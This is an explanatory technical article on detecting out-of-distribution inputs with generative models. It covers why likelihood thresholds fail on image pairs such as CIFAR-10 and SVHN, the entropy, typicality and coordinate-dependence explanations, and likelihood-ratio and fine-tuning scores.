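# Detecting out-of-distribution inputs with generative models: likelihood-ratio and fine-tuning scores

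## Detecting unfamiliar inputs with a generative model

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of deciding whether an input comes from the same distribution as a machine-learning model's training data. Inputs that do are in-distribution (ID), and all others are out-of-distribution (OOD). The task is needed because most models return an answer for any input. *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of software that identifies bacteria from DNA. It cites estimates that 60 to 80% of genomic sequences belong to bacteria that nobody has yet identified. A classifier can assign such a sequence to one of its known classes with high confidence.

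A generative model learns the distribution of its training data and can assign a likelihood to any new input, so one way to detect unfamiliar inputs is to flag those with low likelihood. Because this sometimes fails badly, researchers have compared two likelihoods instead of thresholding one. The second may come from a separate reference model, or from the same model after a little extra training on the input being tested.

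### The task and a running example

CIFAR-10 is a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, such as frogs, ships and horses, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. SVHN is a set of house numbers cropped from street photographs. Chen, Xie and colleagues (2021) point out in *DOI* that a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 may recognise a house number as a horse. A detector should flag the house number before the classifier labels it. In this example, p_in is the distribution behind the CIFAR-10 photographs and p_out is the one behind the house numbers.

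The detector is trained without any house numbers from SVHN. With examples from both CIFAR-10 and SVHN, the problem would be nearly trivial. Chen and colleagues included a pair of datasets in their benchmark only if an ordinary two-class classifier trained on both could separate them almost perfectly, and CIFAR-10 and SVHN are one of their pairs. Detection is hard because whoever builds the detector cannot know whether the next unfamiliar input will be a house number, a face or plain static.

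House numbers are a *semantic* shift because they belong to none of the ten classes. A frog photograph with added noise would be a *covariate* shift, since the right label is still "frog". An unusual input is not necessarily OOD. A ship photographed from directly above may be rare in CIFAR-10, but it is in-distribution if it came from p_in. Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, describe several neighbouring fields that differ mainly in their set-up. In anomaly detection, for instance, the training data may contain a few abnormal samples.

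### Why not use a classifier's confidence

Many systems already contain a classifier, and using its confidence requires almost no extra computation. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed flagging an input when the highest class probability is low. This worked well in many of their tests, though a classifier of handwritten digits gave random noise an average confidence of 91%. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, the extended version of a position paper, object to this approach in principle. A classifier trained on cats and dogs learns whatever features separate the two, and an airplane may happen to have some of them. Confidence measures how sure the classifier is about which known label fits, not whether the input came from somewhere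 else. It can therefore be low for a familiar but ambiguous input, such as a photograph with several objects in it, and high for an unfamiliar one. In their tests of 14 image classifiers, with cutoffs that accepted 95% of familiar images, confidence-type scores accepted over 60% of unfamiliar images on average. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) reports a similar gap, on other benchmarks, between detectors given only familiar data and an oracle given both kinds. It also traces one very poor result to a benchmark that had included a class from the training data among the "unfamiliar" ones.

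Li and colleagues extend their criticism of OOD detectors to generative models, even though these need no labels and model the inputs themselves. A detector should estimate the probability that x is OOD, which depends on how likely x is under other distributions as well as under p_in. A single trained model estimates only the likelihood under p_in.

### Likelihood, entropy and KL divergence

A generative model is a probability distribution over possible inputs, with adjustable parameters θ that are usually the weights of a neural network. It assigns each input x a probability p_θ(x), or a probability density if x is continuous. For an image this number is extremely small, so researchers work with its logarithm, the log-likelihood log p_θ(x). The log-likelihood is measured in *nats* if the logarithm is natural and in *bits* if it is base 2; a nat is about 1.44 bits.

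Image papers often divide the negative log-likelihood in bits by the number of values in the image, which gives *bits per dimension*. Lower is better. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values, and each value is one of 256 levels. A model that gives all levels equal probability scores exactly 8 bits per dimension. In *Pixel Recurrent Neural Networks* (van den Oord, Kalchbrenner and Kavukcuoglu, 2016), the best model trained on CIFAR-10 scored 3.00 on the test images. A compression program built on that model would need 3.00 bits per colour value, plus a small overhead. For a whole image, this score corresponds to a log-likelihood of −9,216 bits, or about −6,388 nats. Because an image has so many values, a gap of only 0.1 bits per dimension is about 307 bits per image, or a factor of about 2^307 in probability.

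The *entropy* of a distribution p is the average of −log p(x) over samples from p itself:

H(p) = −Σ p(x) log p(x)

It measures how unpredictable the samples are, and no code can compress them below it on average. The *KL divergence* from q to p is the average of log q(x) − log p(x) over samples from q:

KL(q‖p) = Σ q(x) [log q(x) − log p(x)]

It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions agree.

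For example, suppose a model of a fair coin gives heads a probability of 90%. The coin has an entropy of 0.69 nats per toss, and the model's average negative log-likelihood on those tosses is 1.20 nats. The difference of 0.51 nats is the KL divergence from the coin to the model. The divergence from the model to the coin is 0.37 nats, so the order of the arguments matters.

For images too, the average of −log p_θ(x) over in-distribution inputs equals H(p_in) + KL(p_in‖p_θ). Training cannot change the entropy of the data, H(p_in), so raising the average log-likelihood is equivalent to lowering the KL divergence, as *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (Theis, van den Oord and Bethge, 2015) observes. Because the average covers only in-distribution inputs, training on CIFAR-10 constrains the likelihood of a house-number image only indirectly, through the model's design and the rule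 that probabilities sum to one.

### Three kinds of model

**Autoregressive models** break an image into a sequence and predict each value from those before it. The probability of the whole is the product of the predictions, so the log-likelihood is a sum:

log p_θ(x) = Σ_d log p_θ(x_d | x_1, …, x_{d−1})

The PixelCNN of van den Oord and colleagues goes through the image row by row. At each pixel it predicts red from the earlier pixels, then green given red, then blue given both, assigning a probability to each of the 256 levels every time. Generating an image is slow because the model must produce the values one at a time, but it can score an existing image quickly by computing all 3,072 terms in parallel. Ren and colleagues use the same decomposition for DNA, with four letters in place of 256 levels.

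**Normalizing flows** start from noise z with a simple known distribution, usually a Gaussian, and turn it into an image with an invertible function, x = f(z). To score an image, one runs the function backwards to find z, looks up the density of z, and corrects for how much f stretches space at that point. *From Classical Probabilistic Latent Variable Models to Modern Generative AI* (2025) gives the formula:

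log p_θ(x) = log p(z) − log |det(∂f/∂z)|

The determinant measures how much f changes volume locally. Where f doubles the volume of a small region, the same probability covers twice the space, so the density halves and the log-likelihood falls by log 2. Real flows chain many simple layers and add up their corrections to the log-likelihood. The result is exact, but every layer must be invertible, and *If generative AI is the answer, what is the question?* (2025) notes that this requirement can limit what a flow expresses.

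A flow gives a density over continuous values, but pixel values are whole numbers, so a flow could reach an arbitrarily high likelihood by concentrating density on the whole numbers. Theis and colleagues recommend adding uniform noise to the pixels to prevent this. The average log-likelihood on the noisy images is then a lower bound on that of a corresponding discrete model, which makes the two kinds of model comparable.

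**Variational autoencoders** (VAEs) posit a hidden code behind each image, the *latent variable* z. The model draws z from a fixed prior distribution p(z), and a network called the *decoder* turns it into a distribution over images, p_θ(x|z). The likelihood of x is then an average over every possible code, which nobody can compute exactly for a realistic network. A second network, the *encoder*, therefore takes x and proposes a distribution q(z|x) over the codes that could have produced it. With these parts one can compute the *evidence lower bound*, or ELBO:

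ELBO(x) = E_q[log p_θ(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x)‖p(z)) ≤ log p_θ(x)

The first term is high when the decoder can reconstruct x well from the encoder's codes. With Gaussian decoder noise, a common choice, it is a negative squared reconstruction error plus a constant. The second term penalizes codes that stray from the prior. As *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) points out, the inequality holds for every choice of q. The gap between the two sides is the KL divergence from q(z|x) to the true distribution of codes given x, so a poor encoder makes the ELBO underestimate the model's log-likelihood for an image. Papers on VAEs often report the ELBO as if it were the log-likelihood, but the difference matters for detection because an encoder trained on frogs and ships may do worse on house numbers.

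The simplest detector for any of the three is the *likelihood threshold*, which flags x as OOD when log p_θ(x), or the ELBO used in its place, falls below a cutoff. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Järve, Haavel and Kull, 2025) shows that likelihood is the optimal score if OOD inputs are spread uniformly over the input space. Real OOD inputs are not spread uniformly, and the rule fails on the running example because models trained on CIFAR-10 tend to assign higher likelihoods to SVHN images than to CIFAR-10 images.

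### Measuring a detector

A detector gives every input a score, and from here on a higher score means the input is more likely OOD. For the likelihood threshold, the score is −log p_θ(x). OOD is the positive class, as in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026), so the *true positive rate* is the share of OOD inputs that the detector flags, and the *false positive rate* is the share of ID inputs that it flags.

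Suppose a detector gives three CIFAR-10 photographs the scores 1, 2 and 4, and two house numbers the scores 3 and 5. Lowering the cutoff step by step catches more house numbers at the price of more false alarms:

| Flag scores of at least | House numbers flagged | Photographs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 3 |
| 4 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 3 |
| 3 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 3 |
| 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 3 |
| 1 | 2 of 2 | 3 of 3 |

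The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate, and the *AUROC* is the area under it. The AUROC also equals the probability that a random OOD input scores higher than a random ID input, with ties counting half, which is easier to calculate by hand. The two house numbers and three photographs form 6 pairs. One house number's score of 5 is higher than the scores of all three photographs, and the other's score of 3 is higher than two of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5. Multiplying every score by −1 would reverse the order of every pair and lower the AUROC to 0.17, so a value far below 0.5 means that the score separates the two groups but ranks them in the wrong order.

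The *false positive rate at 95% true positives*, or FPR95, is the fraction of in-distribution inputs wrongly flagged at the cutoff that catches 95% of OOD inputs. With only two house numbers, reaching 95% means catching both. This requires lowering the cutoff to 3, which also flags one photograph in three, so the FPR95 is 33%.

Many papers instead count ID inputs as the positives, including *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) and the position paper by Li and colleagues. Their FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs the detector accepts when it accepts 95% of ID inputs. In the example, the detector has to accept all three photographs, so it flags only scores above 4 and misses one of the two house numbers, which gives an FPR95 of 50% for the same five scores. As Hendrycks and Gimpel note, the AUROC is the same under either convention, provided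 the sign of the score changes along with the labels. FPR95 figures from different papers are comparable only if they treat the same class as positive. Neither measure determines where to put the cutoff when no OOD data are available.

### Two scores that compare likelihoods

The *ratio score* compares the trained model with a second model, the reference model p_ref:

R(x) = log p_ref(x) − log p_θ(x)

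*Fine-tuning* means continuing the training of an already trained model, usually briefly and on new data, and the *likelihood gain* compares the model with a copy of itself, p_γ, after a few such steps on the test input or test set:

G(x) = log p_γ(x) − log p_θ(x)

R and G both have the form "log-likelihood under another model, minus log-likelihood under the trained model", and both should be high for a house number. The reference model in R usually exists before any test input arrives, whereas p_γ differs from p_θ only because of the test data. The rule for G, which Chen and colleagues call the fine-tune criterion, classifies an input as OOD if fine-tuning raises its likelihood. Their formula and the one from Ren and colleagues subtract in the opposite order, so a low value indicates OOD, and both need a change of sign to match G and R.

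## Why a threshold on likelihood fails

Bishop (1994) proposed the likelihood threshold in *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* and demonstrated it on a system for monitoring oil flow in pipelines. One can set the threshold so that, say, 95% of in-distribution inputs have a likelihood above it.

The obstacle to using a likelihood threshold on images seemed practical, since nobody could learn a good enough density. Flows and autoregressive models removed much of that obstacle, but the threshold then failed in an unexpected way.

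### The reversal

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained Glow, a normalizing flow, on CIFAR-10 and scored both CIFAR-10 and SVHN test images. They trained a second Glow on FashionMNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothing, and tested it on the handwritten digits of MNIST. The results are in bits per dimension, so lower numbers mean higher likelihood:

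| Trained on | Training images | Test images | Unfamiliar images | Constant image | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.386 | 3.464 | 2.389 (SVHN) | 0.589 | 15.773 |
| FashionMNIST | 2.902 | 2.958 | 1.833 (MNIST) | 0.339 | 8.686 |

SVHN house numbers take about 1.1 fewer bits per dimension to encode than CIFAR-10 test photographs, or about 3,300 fewer bits per image. The whole histogram of SVHN likelihoods lies to the right of the CIFAR-10 histogram, so outliers do not explain the gap. A likelihood threshold catches random noise but misses a plain grey square, which gets a higher likelihood than any of the real images.

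The same thing happened with a PixelCNN and a VAE. A Glow trained on CelebA, a set of celebrity faces, also gave SVHN the higher likelihood. One trained on ImageNet, a large and varied photograph collection, gave much higher likelihoods to SVHN, and slightly higher ones to CIFAR-10, than to ImageNet itself. But the effect did not occur in reverse. A Glow trained on SVHN gave CIFAR-10 the lower likelihood, as one would hope.

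Nalisnick and colleagues ruled out several simple explanations. Stopping the training early would not have helped, because SVHN had a higher likelihood than CIFAR-10 throughout training. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained flows changed almost nothing. The volume correction in the flow's formula seemed a possible cause, because it was what raised SVHN's likelihood above CIFAR-10's. But when they built a flow whose correction is the same for every image, SVHN still had the higher likelihood.

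### Entropy and divergence

The average log-likelihood of OOD inputs splits into an entropy and a KL divergence, just as it does for ID inputs. Adding and subtracting log p_out(x) inside the average gives

E_out[log p_θ(x)] = E_out[log p_out(x)] − E_out[log p_out(x) − log p_θ(x)] = −H(p_out) − KL(p_out‖p_θ)

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, compare the two averages to explain the reversal. OOD inputs have the higher average log-likelihood when

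H(p_out) + KL(p_out‖p_θ) < H(p_in) + KL(p_in‖p_θ)

For a perfect model, p_θ = p_in, the last term is zero and the condition becomes

KL(p_out‖p_in) < H(p_in) − H(p_out)

Even a perfect model of the in-distribution (ID) data assigns a higher average log-likelihood to out-of-distribution (OOD) data if the OOD data's entropy is lower than the ID data's by more than the KL divergence between them. Better training therefore cannot prevent this.

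In published results, a Glow trained on SVHN needs 2.057 bits per dimension for SVHN test images, so the entropy of SVHN is at most about that. The CIFAR-10 model needs 2.389 for the same images, so its KL term for SVHN is at least 0.33 bits per dimension, or about 1,000 bits per image. The KL term therefore does raise the number of bits the CIFAR-10 model needs for SVHN images, but it would have to be at least 1.4 bits per dimension to bring them level with the CIFAR-10 photographs at 3.464.

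OOD inputs can have a higher average log-likelihood than ID inputs even if most individual OOD inputs don't score higher than most ID inputs. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem use Chebyshev's inequality to bound how often a random pair is in the wrong order. Let μ be the average log-likelihood of OOD inputs minus that of ID inputs, and let σ² be the sum of the two variances of the log-likelihood. If μ is positive, a random OOD input has a higher likelihood than a random ID input with probability at least 1 − σ²/μ².

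### Two Gaussians

The reversal does not require a neural network. Zhang and Wischik (2022), in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, show it with two Gaussians that have the same mean. Take p_in = N(0, 1) and p_out = N(0, 0.1²), and let the model be perfect. Then

log p_θ(x) = −½ log 2π − x²/2

The average of x² is 1 for ID inputs and 0.01 for OOD inputs, so the average log-likelihoods are −1.419 and −0.924 nats. (Zhang and Wischik mistakenly print the constant with a plus sign instead of a minus, but this shifts both averages equally.) The difference in entropy, 2.303 nats, exceeds the KL divergence, 1.808 nats, so the condition for reversal holds. Subtracting the KL divergence from the entropy difference gives 0.495 nats, which is the gap between the average log-likelihoods.

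With a single dimension, the threshold already has an AUROC of about 0.06. If each input instead has 3,072 independent dimensions, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image, the gap in mean log-likelihood grows to about 1,520 nats, while the standard deviation of the ID log-likelihood is only about 39. By Chebyshev's inequality, the chance of a wrongly ordered pair is then above 99.9%, and the true AUROC is effectively zero.

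p_in almost never produces samples in the region where its density is highest, because that region has so little volume. In 3,072 dimensions, samples from N(0, 1) lie close to a sphere of radius √3072, or about 55, around the origin. The OOD samples lie about 5.5 from the origin, where the density is higher. The inputs whose log-likelihood is close to the average form the *typical set*, and nearly all samples come from it. In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019), Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues suggest that image models behave the same way. An all-black image had the highest density of any input they tried on a FashionMNIST model, but they never saw the model generate one. Similarly, samples from a CIFAR-10 model don't look like house numbers.

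This account is consistent with the one based on entropy. Typical sets explain how an input can have a high density even though the model would never generate it, and we can use the entropy condition to identify which datasets will contain such inputs. Zhang and Wischik conclude from the example that low density is a reasonable sign of an outlier, but that inputs from another distribution need not be outliers. The value 0.05, for instance, is ordinary under N(0, 1) even when it comes from another distribution.

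In their 2018 paper, Nalisnick and colleagues had already tried to show that real images resemble this example. They expanded the log-likelihood to second order around a mean x₀ shared by both datasets:

E_out[log p_θ] − E_in[log p_θ] ≈ ½ Tr{∇² log p_θ(x₀) (Σ_out − Σ_in)}

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of each dataset and ∇² log p_θ is the curvature of the log-likelihood. In the Gaussian example the curvature is −1 and the variances differ by −0.99, so the formula gives exactly 0.495. For a flow with a constant volume correction and a Gaussian latent distribution, the relevant curvature is negative for any weights. SVHN has roughly the same mean as CIFAR-10 and a smaller variance in all three colour channels, so the formula predicts a higher likelihood for SVHN. It also predicts that moving pixel values towards mid-grey raises the likelihood of any image set, and doing so raised the likelihood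 of both CIFAR-10 and SVHN.

The authors call the approximation crude. The derivation also treats pixels as uncorrelated, although neighbouring pixels in photographs are strongly correlated and flows rely heavily on these correlations. The correct prediction gives the argument some support, but the formula probably leaves out much of what a real flow does.

### Simple images and shared pixel statistics

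Entropy is hard to estimate in high dimensions, and Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem did not measure it for any image set. The closest measurable substitute is an image's size after lossless compression, for example as a PNG. Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019) compared compressed size with likelihood on 12 datasets in *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models*. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation was stronger than −0.9 with every compressor they tried. Length has a similar effect in text, since every extra word lowers the log-likelihood.

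They also varied complexity directly by starting from random noise and averaging the pixels over larger and larger blocks until each image was a single colour. The likelihood rose at every step, although none of these images resembles anything in CIFAR-10.

The AUROCs of the plain threshold follow the same order. With a Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC was 0.001 for MNIST, 0.083 for SVHN and 1.000 for noise. For photograph collections such as CIFAR-100 and CelebA, it was between 0.58 and 0.67. Complexity therefore explains the extremes well but does little to separate one set of photographs from another. Serrà and colleagues later used compressed size to correct the likelihood.

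Correlations don't show whether entropy causes the failure. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, tested this with Glow by adding Gaussian noise to the SVHN images only, which must raise their entropy. The AUROC rose steadily and came close to 1 once the noise had a standard deviation of about 0.01, or two to three of the 256 pixel levels, which would still leave the house numbers easy for a person to read. The paper also shows that the problem persists in newer flows, since a ResFlow trained on CIFAR-10 had an AUROC of 0.026 on SVHN.

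This is the best evidence for the entropy explanation, but it does not fully isolate the effect of entropy. Noise also changes the fine texture of an image, so it can alter the KL divergence too, which Kim and Yoon say they cannot control.

The experiment requires knowing which images are OOD, so it can't serve as a detector either. To make it usable, Kim and Yoon add more noise to an image the less it resembles the training images. They measure resemblance with a separate pretrained network. This method raised the AUROC on SVHN to 0.992. The AUROC was 0.994 when they gave the flow only the noise, without the image, so on this pair of datasets the flow's likelihood mostly reflects the amount of noise. The resemblance score alone, without the flow, reached 0.995.

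The entropy argument assumes a perfect model, and this is a weak point. House numbers and CIFAR-10 photographs hardly overlap, if at all. If they do not overlap, a perfect model of CIFAR-10 would give every house number a likelihood of zero, the KL divergence would be infinite, and no difference in entropy could reverse the ranking. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem therefore accept that poor model fit may be part of the problem. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue, however, that even slight Gaussian noise on the images makes the two distributions overlap. The divergence is then finite but could still be very large.

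*Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2020) explains why the penalty for house numbers is so small in real models. It found that flows rely mostly on correlations between nearby pixels, which are much the same in any structured image. A flow trained on ImageNet transformed CelebA faces in the same way as its own training images. Redesigning the layers so that the flow had to learn more about its particular training data improved detection. The entropy of the datasets had not changed, so the improvement must have come from the model.

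In *Local Diagnostics of Continuous Normalizing Flow for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Cao, Lu and colleagues (2026) report that a flow for speech synthesis, like the image models, assigns high likelihoods to out-of-distribution inputs. They also attribute this to likelihood depending more on low-level structure than on meaning.

These explanations are largely compatible because they concern different terms of the same sum. Low entropy raises the expected log-likelihood of simple images, and the divergence term is too small to cancel this when a model has learned mainly generic pixel statistics.

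### Density depends on the coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh object that measuring the same inputs on a different scale changes their densities, for the same reason that a flow needs a volume correction. This objection would hold even if models were perfect and entropies equal.

Suppose x lies between 0 and 1 and has density 2x. The density is 1.8 at x = 0.9 and 0.2 at x = 0.1, so a threshold on likelihood would flag 0.1 first. If we record x³ instead, we lose no information, but each density is divided by the slope of x³, 3x². The density for x = 0.9 falls to 0.74 and the density for x = 0.1 rises to 6.7, so the threshold would flag 0.9 first. If we record x², every point has density 1 and the threshold cannot rank them.

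Le Lan and Dinh prove that, for almost any continuous distribution, one change of coordinates makes the density uniform and another gives the points nearly any ranking by density. In two or more dimensions, a change of coordinates can swap the densities of a chosen inlier and a chosen outlier even while leaving the overall distribution, such as a standard Gaussian, unchanged. *Anomaly Detection under Coordinate Transformations* (2022) works through an example in which a search for low-density events fails after a change of variables.

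Pixel values are less contrived than such coordinates, but they are also somewhat arbitrary, since they depend on the camera's sensor, the processing and how the picture was shrunk. Le Lan and Dinh give an example in ordinary pixel space, an image made of many near-black pixels, a few white ones and even fewer of one dark grey. A viewer would pick out the white pixels as odd. But they have the same density as the black pixels, which are spread over a thousand times as much colour space, so a threshold on density flags only the grey pixels.

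The proofs cover continuous inputs. A PixelCNN assigns probabilities to integer pixel values, and relabelling those values does not change their probabilities. With discrete inputs like these, the arbitrary choice is which inputs to count as the same, for instance how finely to divide the colour scale.

The argument rules out a general guarantee that a likelihood threshold will detect OOD inputs. It does not imply that SVHN in particular will receive higher likelihoods than CIFAR-10, so it does not compete with explanations of the experiments. Even for uniformly spread OOD inputs, whether likelihood is the optimal score depends on the coordinates, because inputs that are uniform in one set of coordinates need not be uniform in another. Using the threshold therefore assumes something about where OOD inputs fall.

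### The typicality test

If OOD inputs can have likelihoods that are too high, the simplest repair is to flag those as well. Nalisnick and colleagues do this in their 2019 paper with a test for whether inputs belong to the typical set. For a batch of M inputs that all come from the same source, they compute

ε̂ = | −(1/M) Σ_m log p_θ(x_m) − H(p_θ) |

and flag the whole batch as OOD if ε̂ is large. They estimate the model's entropy H(p_θ) by the average negative log-likelihood of the training set. For the cutoff, they draw many random batches of size M from held-out ID data, compute ε̂ for each, and take the 99th percentile.

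In the two-Gaussian example, the test works perfectly even for M = 1, since OOD inputs lie 1,520 nats from the average and the ID standard deviation is 39. Likelihoods overlap more on real data, and batches help because averaging reduces the spread. With a Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of SVHN batches at M = 2 and all of them at M = 10, with about 1% false alarms. Needing batches is a serious restriction if unfamiliar inputs arrive one at a time, mixed with familiar ones.

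The test also misses any OOD data whose likelihood is average. In the Gaussian example, the input whose 3,072 coordinates all equal 1 has a log-likelihood of −1.419 per dimension, exactly the ID average, so it passes, although N(0, 1) would never produce anything like it. As Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem explain, the test accounts for the entropy of the training data but not that of the incoming data, where low entropy can offset a large divergence.

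Nalisnick and colleagues found real cases of this. A Glow model trained on CelebA gave CIFAR-10 images nearly the same likelihoods as faces, and the test could not separate them at any batch size. With a PixelCNN trained on FashionMNIST, the test flagged only 1% of batches of 25 NotMNIST images, which show letters in various typefaces. With a VAE, it flagged all of them, so the outcome depends on the model as well as the data.

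There is a further cost, because ignoring the direction of a deviation throws away information wherever the plain threshold was working. Kim and Yoon compared the two scores, using an entropy-based version of typicality:

| Trained on | Unfamiliar images | AUROC, likelihood threshold | AUROC, typicality |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.026 | 0.887 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.016 | 0.949 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.997 | 0.994 |
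| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.880 | 0.770 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.635 | 0.363 |

In the last row, the likelihoods of the faces tend to be closer to the CIFAR-10 average than those of the CIFAR-10 test images, so typicality ranks the two groups in the wrong order. The FashionMNIST row is also surprising, because the plain threshold works fairly well on a pair that Nalisnick and colleagues had found reversed. Kim and Yoon used a different flow and enlarged the images to 32 × 32 pixels in three channels, so a reversal on one pair of datasets may not occur in another set-up.

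Changing coordinates defeats typicality too. Where the density is uniform, every input has exactly the average log-likelihood and the test accepts everything.

### Where the plain threshold works

Outside images, the threshold can be a strong method. Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026), in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, tested it on 47 datasets of ordinary tables. A simple flow with a likelihood threshold had a mean AUROC of 0.858 and the best average rank of 14 methods. They chose each method's settings to maximize its average AUROC on these same datasets, so the absolute figures are probably too high, though every method had this advantage.

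They attribute the difference to two properties of tabular data. Most of the datasets have fewer than 100 columns, compared with 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, so a small gap per dimension adds up to less. Columns are also less correlated than neighbouring pixels, so a flow has fewer generic patterns to exploit.

Their claim that the reversal is rare depends partly on how they define it. They count a failure only if most competing methods do better by more than a set margin. On the yeast dataset, the flow's AUROC was below 0.5, but so were those of most of the competing methods, and they attribute this to the dataset being difficult.

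The threshold can work on images too, for some kinds of unfamiliar input. Schwarzer, Loevenich and colleagues (2026), in *FlowGuard*, used it against model stealing, in which an attacker sends a classifier many synthetic inputs and trains a copy on its answers. Their flow, trained on CIFAR-10, caught 96.5% of the queries from one attack and all of those from another, but wrongly flagged 17% of legitimate images. This was a single run with 200 queries per attack, and an attacker who knew about the flow could try to raise the likelihood of the queries. The researchers warn that whether unfamiliar inputs fall at the low or the high end of the likelihood range has to be checked for each model and dataset, which they could do because they had examples of the attacks.

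## Why dividing by a second likelihood helps, and when it does not

Thresholding the likelihood uses no information about where OOD inputs are likely to fall. If we knew both p_in and p_out exactly, the best detector would threshold their ratio, as Neyman and Pearson showed in 1933.

### The best possible ranking

The *Neyman–Pearson lemma* concerns the detector that flags x when

p_out(x) / p_in(x) > τ

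for some cutoff τ. According to the lemma, no other detector with the same false positive rate catches a larger share of OOD inputs. Flagging x adds p_in(x) to the false positive rate and p_out(x) to the true positive rate, so it pays to start with the inputs that have the highest ratio. Any other detector with the same false positive rate has to leave out some inputs whose ratio is above τ and flag others whose ratio is τ or less. Both groups have the same total probability under p_in, so the exchange cannot increase the total under p_out.

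Because the ratio has the highest true positive rate at every false positive rate, it also has the highest possible AUROC. Paplhám and colleagues note that the same score is optimal whether one caps one kind of error or weighs the two kinds against each other, and only the cutoff changes. The optimal score also does not depend on what a classifier predicts for x. It measures where x came from, and a classifier may still label an OOD input correctly or an in-distribution input incorrectly.

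The Bayesian version starts from the share w of incoming inputs that are OOD. By Bayes' rule,

P(OOD | x) = w p_out(x) / [w p_out(x) + (1 − w) p_in(x)]

Li and colleagues say a detector should estimate this probability. It increases with p_out(x)/p_in(x), so both rank inputs in the same order. If 1% of inputs are OOD, x is equally likely to be OOD or in-distribution when the ratio is 99. A different proportion of OOD inputs would change that cutoff but not the ranking.

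In practice p_out is unknown. Zhang and Wischik call any distribution that stands in for it an *OOD proxy*. The proxy is the reference model p_ref in the ratio score R(x) = log p_ref(x) − log p_θ(x). Zhang and Wischik show that several published detectors have this form and differ mainly in the proxy.

### The plain threshold is also a ratio

If p_ref(x) is the same for every x, R(x) is a constant minus log p_θ(x), which ranks inputs exactly as the likelihood threshold does. Zhang and Wischik trace this choice of reference to Bishop's *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*. They conclude that the plain threshold was already a likelihood ratio with a poor guess at p_out, so the ratio is not a patch for a method that failed on images.

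For images, a constant reference assigns equal probability to every combination of pixel values, so its samples are random noise. It needs 8 bits per dimension for any image, so R is the trained model's bits per dimension minus 8. For the Glow trained on CIFAR-10, R averages −4.5 on CIFAR-10 test images, −5.6 on SVHN and +7.8 on random noise. The detector works on noise because the reference is the correct distribution for noise, but it fails on SVHN because the reference is a poor model of house numbers.

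Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2010) observe in *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection* that most work on novelty detection makes this assumption implicitly, and that a density threshold can do arbitrarily badly if novel inputs are concentrated in part of the region where familiar ones occur.

The proxy framework also covers detectors with no generative model. For example, one can flag x when a classifier's predicted class probabilities have high entropy H(y(x)). Zhang and Wischik rewrite this score as a ratio with a reference distribution proportional to e^{H(y(x))} p_in(x), though they can only speculate about what samples from that distribution would look like.

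Almost any score s(x) can be written as a likelihood ratio in the same way. If e^{s(x)} p_in(x) has a finite total over all x, normalizing it gives a reference distribution for which R(x) equals s(x) plus a constant. Calling a detector a likelihood ratio therefore does little to justify it. It still matters whether the reference resembles the OOD inputs the detector will receive.

### What cancels in the ratio

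Assume for now that the trained model is perfect, so p_θ = p_in. The average of R over ID inputs is then a KL divergence with its sign changed:

E_in[R] = E_in[log p_ref(x) − log p_in(x)] = −KL(p_in‖p_ref)

For OOD inputs, the average log-likelihood under any model p is −H(p_out) − KL(p_out‖p), as before. The entropy is the same for p_ref and p_in, so it drops out of the difference:

E_out[R] = KL(p_out‖p_in) − KL(p_out‖p_ref)

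Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem suggest that ratio methods succeed where the plain threshold fails because of this cancellation. House numbers no longer score as in-distribution merely because they have low entropy. On average, R compares the distance of p_out from p_in with its distance from the reference.

OOD inputs have the higher average score when E_out[R] > E_in[R], which is equivalent to

KL(p_out‖p_ref) < KL(p_out‖p_in) + KL(p_in‖p_ref)

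If the reference is the true p_out, the left side is zero and the condition holds whenever p_in and p_out differ. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem require roughly that p_out be no further from the reference than p_in is, which is sufficient for the condition but stricter than necessary.

Entropy can come back through a bad reference. Let p_ref be uniform over V possible images. The divergence from any distribution p to p_ref is then log V − H(p), and the condition becomes

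H(p_in) − H(p_out) < KL(p_out‖p_in)

This is the requirement that the plain likelihood threshold not be reversed. The algebraic cancellation always occurs, but it only helps if the reference likelihood accounts for how simple an image is.

The condition is hard to check in advance because, as Kim and Yoon note, the divergence from OOD data to the model is generally infeasible to compute. R requires only two likelihoods, so one can use the score without knowing the divergences that determine whether it works.

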